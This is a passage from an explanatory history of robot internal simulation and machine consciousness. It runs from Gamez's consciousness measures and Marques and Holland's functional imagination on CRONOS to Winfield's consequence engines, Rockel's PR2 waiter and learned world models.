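The theories also led to different conclusions about whether the network consciously chose where to look. On Gamez's reading of Metzinger, the network consciously rehearsed a movement and consciously carried it out. On his reading of Aleksander, the choice was unconscious and only the resulting view was conscious, with nothing to distinguish a real view from a predicted one. On his reading of Tononi, both the choice and the movement would normally be unconscious.

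None of this gave an absolute amount of consciousness. Gamez would have liked to say that the network had, for example, 5% of the consciousness of an average waking person, but as far as he knew nobody had measured Φ in a waking human brain, so a Φ of 103 could be a lot or almost nothing. The mutual information scores had the same problem. He could show only how consciousness would be distributed across the network according to each theory.

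### Weather in the computer

Gamez nevertheless thought he could reasonably claim to have created "an extremely limited form of consciousness for SIMNOS", since all three theories predicted some. That claim goes further than his results support. The three predictions differ on where the consciousness was, so at least two must be partly wrong, and all three could be entirely wrong.

The weather objection that Rees put to Evans-Pughe applies directly to this claim, since a network that meets a theory's criteria only in simulation may contain no more experience than a simulated storm contains rain. The best answer is that the predictions are conditional. Gamez's calculations support statements of the form "if Tononi's theory is true, and applies to simulated neurons, these are the conscious ones". Rees could accept every such statement and still doubt that the network experienced anything. The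 statements are still useful, because producing them requires making vague theories precise and shows where the theories conflict.

The conditional answer leaves open whether any of the theories is true and whether they apply to simulations at all. Gamez calculated Φ from the connections between simulated neurons, but the simulation ran on two ordinary desktop computers, and an analysis of their circuits might give a very different Φ. He recommended analysing such systems at several levels, including memory addresses, to understand the difference between simulated and physical systems.

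He also argued that experiments could never settle whether the material matters. If surgeons replaced part of a brain with chips that did exactly the same job, the patient would behave the same way and give the same reports, whether or not any experience had been lost. Gamez therefore used a separate scale for this question, ranking machines by how readily people would believe them capable of consciousness, given how closely they resemble a brain. The network came 111th of 192 positions, but this ranking reflects human intuition and is not evidence about the network itself.

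Gamez hoped that robots would eventually report their conscious states, so that researchers could check predictions like his. But a simulated network could give the same report whether or not it had any experience, so a report would not answer Rees either.

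## Imagining actions before taking them, and what came after, 2007 to 2026

Hugo Gravato Marques, the doctoral student who had led the 2007 study of arm control, used SIMNOS itself to rehearse actions, which Gamez's network had not done. In August 2008 he and his colleagues reported that CRONOS had tried out actions in SIMNOS and then carried out one that worked.

### What counts as functional imagination

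Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008), in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, defined functional imagination as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense, and behave better as a result. They measured this improvement by the increase in reward or utility due to the simulation, according to *Probabilistic Online Prediction of Robot Action Results based on Physics Simulation*, Rockel's 2015 doctoral thesis at Hamburg, which took up their idea.

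Because the definition requires that the robot benefit, a robot that ran simulations and ignored the results would not qualify. Neither would CRONOS as it stood in early 2007, when SIMNOS benefited the engineers rather than the robot.

The definition also doesn't cover experience. People who imagine an action often seem to see or feel it, and the group wanted to know what produces these sensations when they don't come from the outside world. They drew on the work of Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund, who argued that thinking is simulated behaviour and perception. On this view, people imagine with much of the same machinery they use to perceive and act. A robot that imagines in this way needs a forward model that turns an imagined command into activity in its sensory system.

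Marques and colleagues identified five components of such an architecture and suggested that together they may be necessary and sufficient. Their abstract does not list the five, but the definition implies most of what the system must do. It needs candidate actions, a way to predict the sensory result of each, and a way to judge that result against a goal. It must also keep the candidates from reaching the real motors until it has chosen one, and then let that one through. These jobs may not correspond one to one with the paper's components. Gamez's network did all of these jobs on a tiny scale.

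The paper also describes how malfunctions in the architecture could produce effects like those of certain human disorders. If the block on the motors failed, the robot would act out whatever it imagined, much as people with REM sleep behaviour disorder act out their dreams. If the robot lost track of which images came from the simulation, it would react to objects that weren't there, as in a hallucination.

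Holland and Goodman had proposed in 2001 to look for malfunctions characteristic of consciousness, so these resemblances mattered to the larger project. But they are weak evidence, because almost any system that can switch between rehearsing and acting can get stuck in the wrong mode, and similar outward effects can have different causes.

The hallucination example also raises a problem for the link with Metzinger. A control system that rehearses actions in SIMNOS has to treat the results as hypothetical, or it would mistake an imagined reach for a completed one. So the model can't be fully transparent to the control system. Holland, Knight and Newcombe had placed the possible consciousness in the simulated agent, which takes its simulated surroundings for the real ones. On their account, the simulated body might be conscious, while the control system uses the results of the imagining. Even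 if functional imagination worked perfectly, that wouldn't settle whether the simulated body experiences anything.

To test the architecture, Marques and colleagues described a scenario with nested physics-based models. One simulated robot stands in for the real machine, and a second simulation inside it serves as its model of itself. This is a sensible first test because the researchers control the difference between the two. If the inner robot is an exact copy of the outer one and the outer one still chooses badly, the fault lies in the architecture, not in the model's accuracy. But success in a nested test is weak evidence about how a real robot would perform, because a real robot's model of itself is never exact.

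### Knocking over an object

The group presented the test on CRONOS at a Nokia workshop on machine consciousness, held in Helsinki on 21 and 22 August 2008. According to Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness Proceedings* (2008), Hesslow chaired the session, in which Gamez also spoke. CRONOS now had 42 degrees of freedom, which matches the builders' 2006 count of 28 with a second arm and hand added.

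Marques and colleagues gave CRONOS the task of knocking down an object on a table. The control system tested possible actions in SIMNOS instead of swinging the real arm until something worked. For each action, the physics engine computed how the simulated arm would move and what would happen to the simulated object. SIMNOS then drew the resulting scene, and the robot's own sensory system evaluated the outcome. Once the system found a suitable action, CRONOS carried it out with its real arm.

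The procedure can be written compactly. Let *s* be the modelled scene, including the robot's posture, and *a* a candidate action. Let *f* be the physics simulation, *r* the drawing of its result as an image, and *V* the visual judgement, which gives 1 if the object has fallen and 0 if it hasn't. The robot carries out an action for which

$$V\big(r(f(s,a))\big) = 1$$

The workshop abstract gives no number of trials, no success rate and no method of choosing candidate actions. It also doesn't state how often an action that worked in SIMNOS worked on the real table, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fraction *p* of candidate actions would really knock the object over. SIMNOS approves a good action with probability *q* and wrongly approves a bad one with probability *e*. If the robot carries out the first action that SIMNOS approves, its chance of success is

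$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)e}$$

With invented values of *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the robot succeeds only half the time, even though the simulation is right about nine actions in ten. This is because most candidates are bad and the simulation wrongly approves some of them. Reducing *e* to 0.01 raises the success rate to about 91%. Even 50% is five times the success rate of swinging at random, so a rough simulation could already provide the benefit that the definition requires.

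Knocking something over is also an easy task, because the hand can hit the object in many places and at many speeds, and the arm carries no load that would change its path. Picking up a cup next to a glass would have been a much harder test of SIMNOS.

The group claimed to have "successfully implemented a model of functional imagination" on a robot approaching human structural complexity. Their description supports the claim that the whole procedure ran, from the simulated attempt to the real movement, which was a real achievement with such an awkward body. It gives less support for the part of the definition about benefit, because showing a benefit would require a comparison with the same robot acting without SIMNOS. Marques and Holland followed the talk with a journal paper, *Architectures for Functional Imagination* (2009). Holland (2010) noted when he posted it on the ECCEROBOT site that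 it describes work with both CRONOS and SIMNOS.

### Turning the robot loose

Holland sounded less triumphant when he spoke to Evans-Pughe for her 2009 article. He had hoped that once the infrastructure was finished, the group could "turn it loose and see what it did and what it preferred doing". He said they had only just got that far a year after the project's official end, which fits the Helsinki talk.

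The two accounts are compatible, because Holland was describing a more ambitious experiment. In Helsinki the researchers set the goal and the robot looked for a way to achieve it. To find out what a robot prefers, its builders have to let it choose the goal, and it then needs some basis for valuing one outcome over another. Functional imagination doesn't supply that basis. A robot can use it to work out which swing will knock the object over, but not to decide whether that is worth doing.

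Holland also spoke of what the group would do "when we get the system running reliably" with CRONOS moving around freely, so it evidently wasn't doing so yet. After that, he foresaw work on SIMNOS's "internal ideas of itself", which seems to have meant more than modelling bones and muscles. The only part he singled out was memory, especially episodic memory (memory of particular past events).

Later in 2009, *Functional Embodied Imagination and Episodic Memory*, by Holland and Marques, considered how to extend their architectures to provide episodic memory. Psychologists had studied episodic memory for over 30 years but had only recently shown how closely it is linked to imagination. People apparently remember an event by reconstructing it, using some of the same processes they use to imagine things that haven't happened.

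SIMNOS looks well suited to this kind of memory. Suppose CRONOS knocks over a glass on Monday. The robot could store the positions of the objects, its own posture and the command it sent, then reconstruct the event on Tuesday by running the simulation from that starting point. This would take far less storage than a video. The robot could also change the command to test whether a higher elbow would have left the glass standing. But if an engineer corrected a muscle's stiffness in the simulation overnight, Tuesday's reconstruction might show the arm missing the glass it had hit, so the robot would also need to store some record of the outcome as a check.

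Holland and Marques offered this extension as a possibility. Six years later, *Prospection in cognition*, a 2015 paper on how people and robots anticipate events, noted that robotics still had no effective framework for integrating episodic memory with procedural memory, the memory of how to do things.

### ECCEROBOT turns to movement

By the time Evans-Pughe's article appeared, Holland had a €3 million European grant for ECCEROBOT, a three-year project with partners in Munich, Zurich and Belgrade and a company called The Robot Studio. CRONOS's body had been the unexpected success of the first project, which Holland compared to "sending a rocket to the Moon and discovering Teflon". A clone of the robot was already being built in Munich.

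The new project kept the physics-based internal model and many of the software components, but it concentrated on precise prediction and control of movement and largely put aside the cognitive side of consciousness. Holland described CRONOS and SIMNOS as the forerunners of the ECCE robots and their simulated counterpart, ECCEOS. ECCEROBOT's *File Repository* includes a publication by Steffen Wittmeier, Marques and others on a new simulator called CALIPER.

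Holland intended to return to machine consciousness with the improved models once ECCEROBOT was over. Improving the models first was probably right, because Gamez had given only an impression of how closely SIMNOS matched CRONOS, and the calculation above suggests that imagining actions is more useful the less often bad ones are approved.

### Robots that simulate themselves to stay safe

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, took up the idea with much simpler bodies. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), he cites Holland's work on machine consciousness as a notable example of putting a robot's simulator inside the robot, and uses Marques and Holland's definition of functional imagination. He deliberately left consciousness out of the paper. He wanted to find out whether robots could use such simulations to predict the actions of others as well as their own.

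In the first half of 2014 Christian Blum, a visiting doctoral student from Berlin, built what Winfield calls a consequence engine for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The engine copied the robot's current surroundings into a simulator, ran each possible next action there and evaluated the results. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield reports that it simulated and evaluated about 30 actions every half second, looking about 70 centimetres ahead for each. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot over WiFi, but he regarded it as logically inside the robot.

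*Experiments in artificial culture*, a later paper on robots of this kind, gives a typical look-ahead of 10 seconds for each of the 30 actions. That comes to 300 seconds of simulated time every half second, or 600 times real time, whereas SIMNOS ran at roughly real time. The difference is presumably due mainly to the body, since a flat simulation of wheeled robots does not have to model elastic muscles or the spread of loads through a skeleton.

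Winfield also gave the simulation a different role. CRONOS relied on SIMNOS to find an action, and without it the robot could only have swung at random. Winfield's consequence engine runs alongside an ordinary controller and mainly vetoes actions with bad predicted results. If the engine breaks down, the robot keeps working, but without foresight. However, a veto can't help a robot whose controller never proposes a good action.

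The experiments compared a robot that used internal simulation with a purely reactive one, a comparison missing from the CRONOS abstract. One e-puck with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five others that moved about with only simple obstacle avoidance. Its simulation had each of them keep its speed and direction unless something was in the way, and updated their positions every half second. The e-puck travelled slightly further than the reactive robot, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. This is good evidence that even a crude internal simulation can improve a robot's behaviour.

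In a second experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would go straight on. Their models were wrong because they did not include the other robot's own predictions. In four of five runs the robots passed without trouble. In the fifth they both turned the same way at once and briefly dodged from side to side, like people trying to pass each other on a pavement.

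Winfield's engineers still had to build the models by hand, as the builders of SIMNOS had. *Artificial consciousness*, a 2023 article on ethical AI, identifies the need to create a model of the robot as the weakness of his approach. The article traces the approach to the theory that conscious interaction takes place in the mind between a model of the body and a model of the world. Holland had argued something very close to this.

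### Serving drinks

Sebastian Rockel used the term "functional imagination" for his own prediction method. He had a PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms, work as a waiter. Such robots usually plan in symbols, with steps like "pick up mug" and "place mug on table". A symbolic planner can find free space on the table and still fail because the arm can't reach it. It also can't determine how fast the robot can drive before a tall pepper mill falls off the robot's tray.

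Rockel's system copied the objects the robot recognised into Gazebo, a robot simulator, and tried out the planned steps there. In 2014 Rockel, Klimentjew and colleagues reported that this let the robot change its plan before the plan failed, and so serve a drink on a cluttered table. Rockel, Konečný and colleagues (2015) extended the predictions to include how long actions would take.

A single simulation can give the wrong result when the robot is unsure of an object's weight or the friction on its tray. Rockel therefore ran several simulations for each setting, such as a given driving speed, and estimated the probability of success. If the object toppled in 4 of 20 runs, the estimated risk would be 20%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but the guest would wait longer. Marques and colleagues describe a search that ends with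 a suitable action, and repeated simulation would have been one way to identify swings that only just worked in SIMNOS.

Rockel compared the simulation with the real robot and found it close to reality. He also concluded from three restaurant scenarios that prediction made the robot more robust and more efficient. The results support Marques and Holland's general idea more than their particular model, because the PR2's conventional body is much easier to simulate than CRONOS's, and most of what could go wrong in the restaurant involved the objects and the space around them.

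### Learned models

More recent systems can learn their models from data, so engineers do not have to enter every dimension and stiffness. *WoW* (2025) describes a learned world model for robots in which images, sounds and forces feed an internal predictive representation. A separate part, the actor, chooses actions based on the simulation. The paper compares this to how people use intuitive physics to think through an action without performing it. The loop is much like the one Marques ran on CRONOS, with learned regularities in place of the physics engine. A learned model can capture effects that no engineer thought to include, but its predictions may violate the laws of mechanics in situations unlike its training data.

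*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists prediction and simulation among their functions but calls a comprehensive internal simulator "unnecessary". A model may need to capture only the relations between objects, what the robot can do with them and what usually follows. That is plausible for the knock-down task, in which the robot mostly needed to know whether its hand would hit the object. Leaving so much out would be harder when CRONOS lifts a full cup, because even predicting the hand's path would require accounting for the rest of the body.
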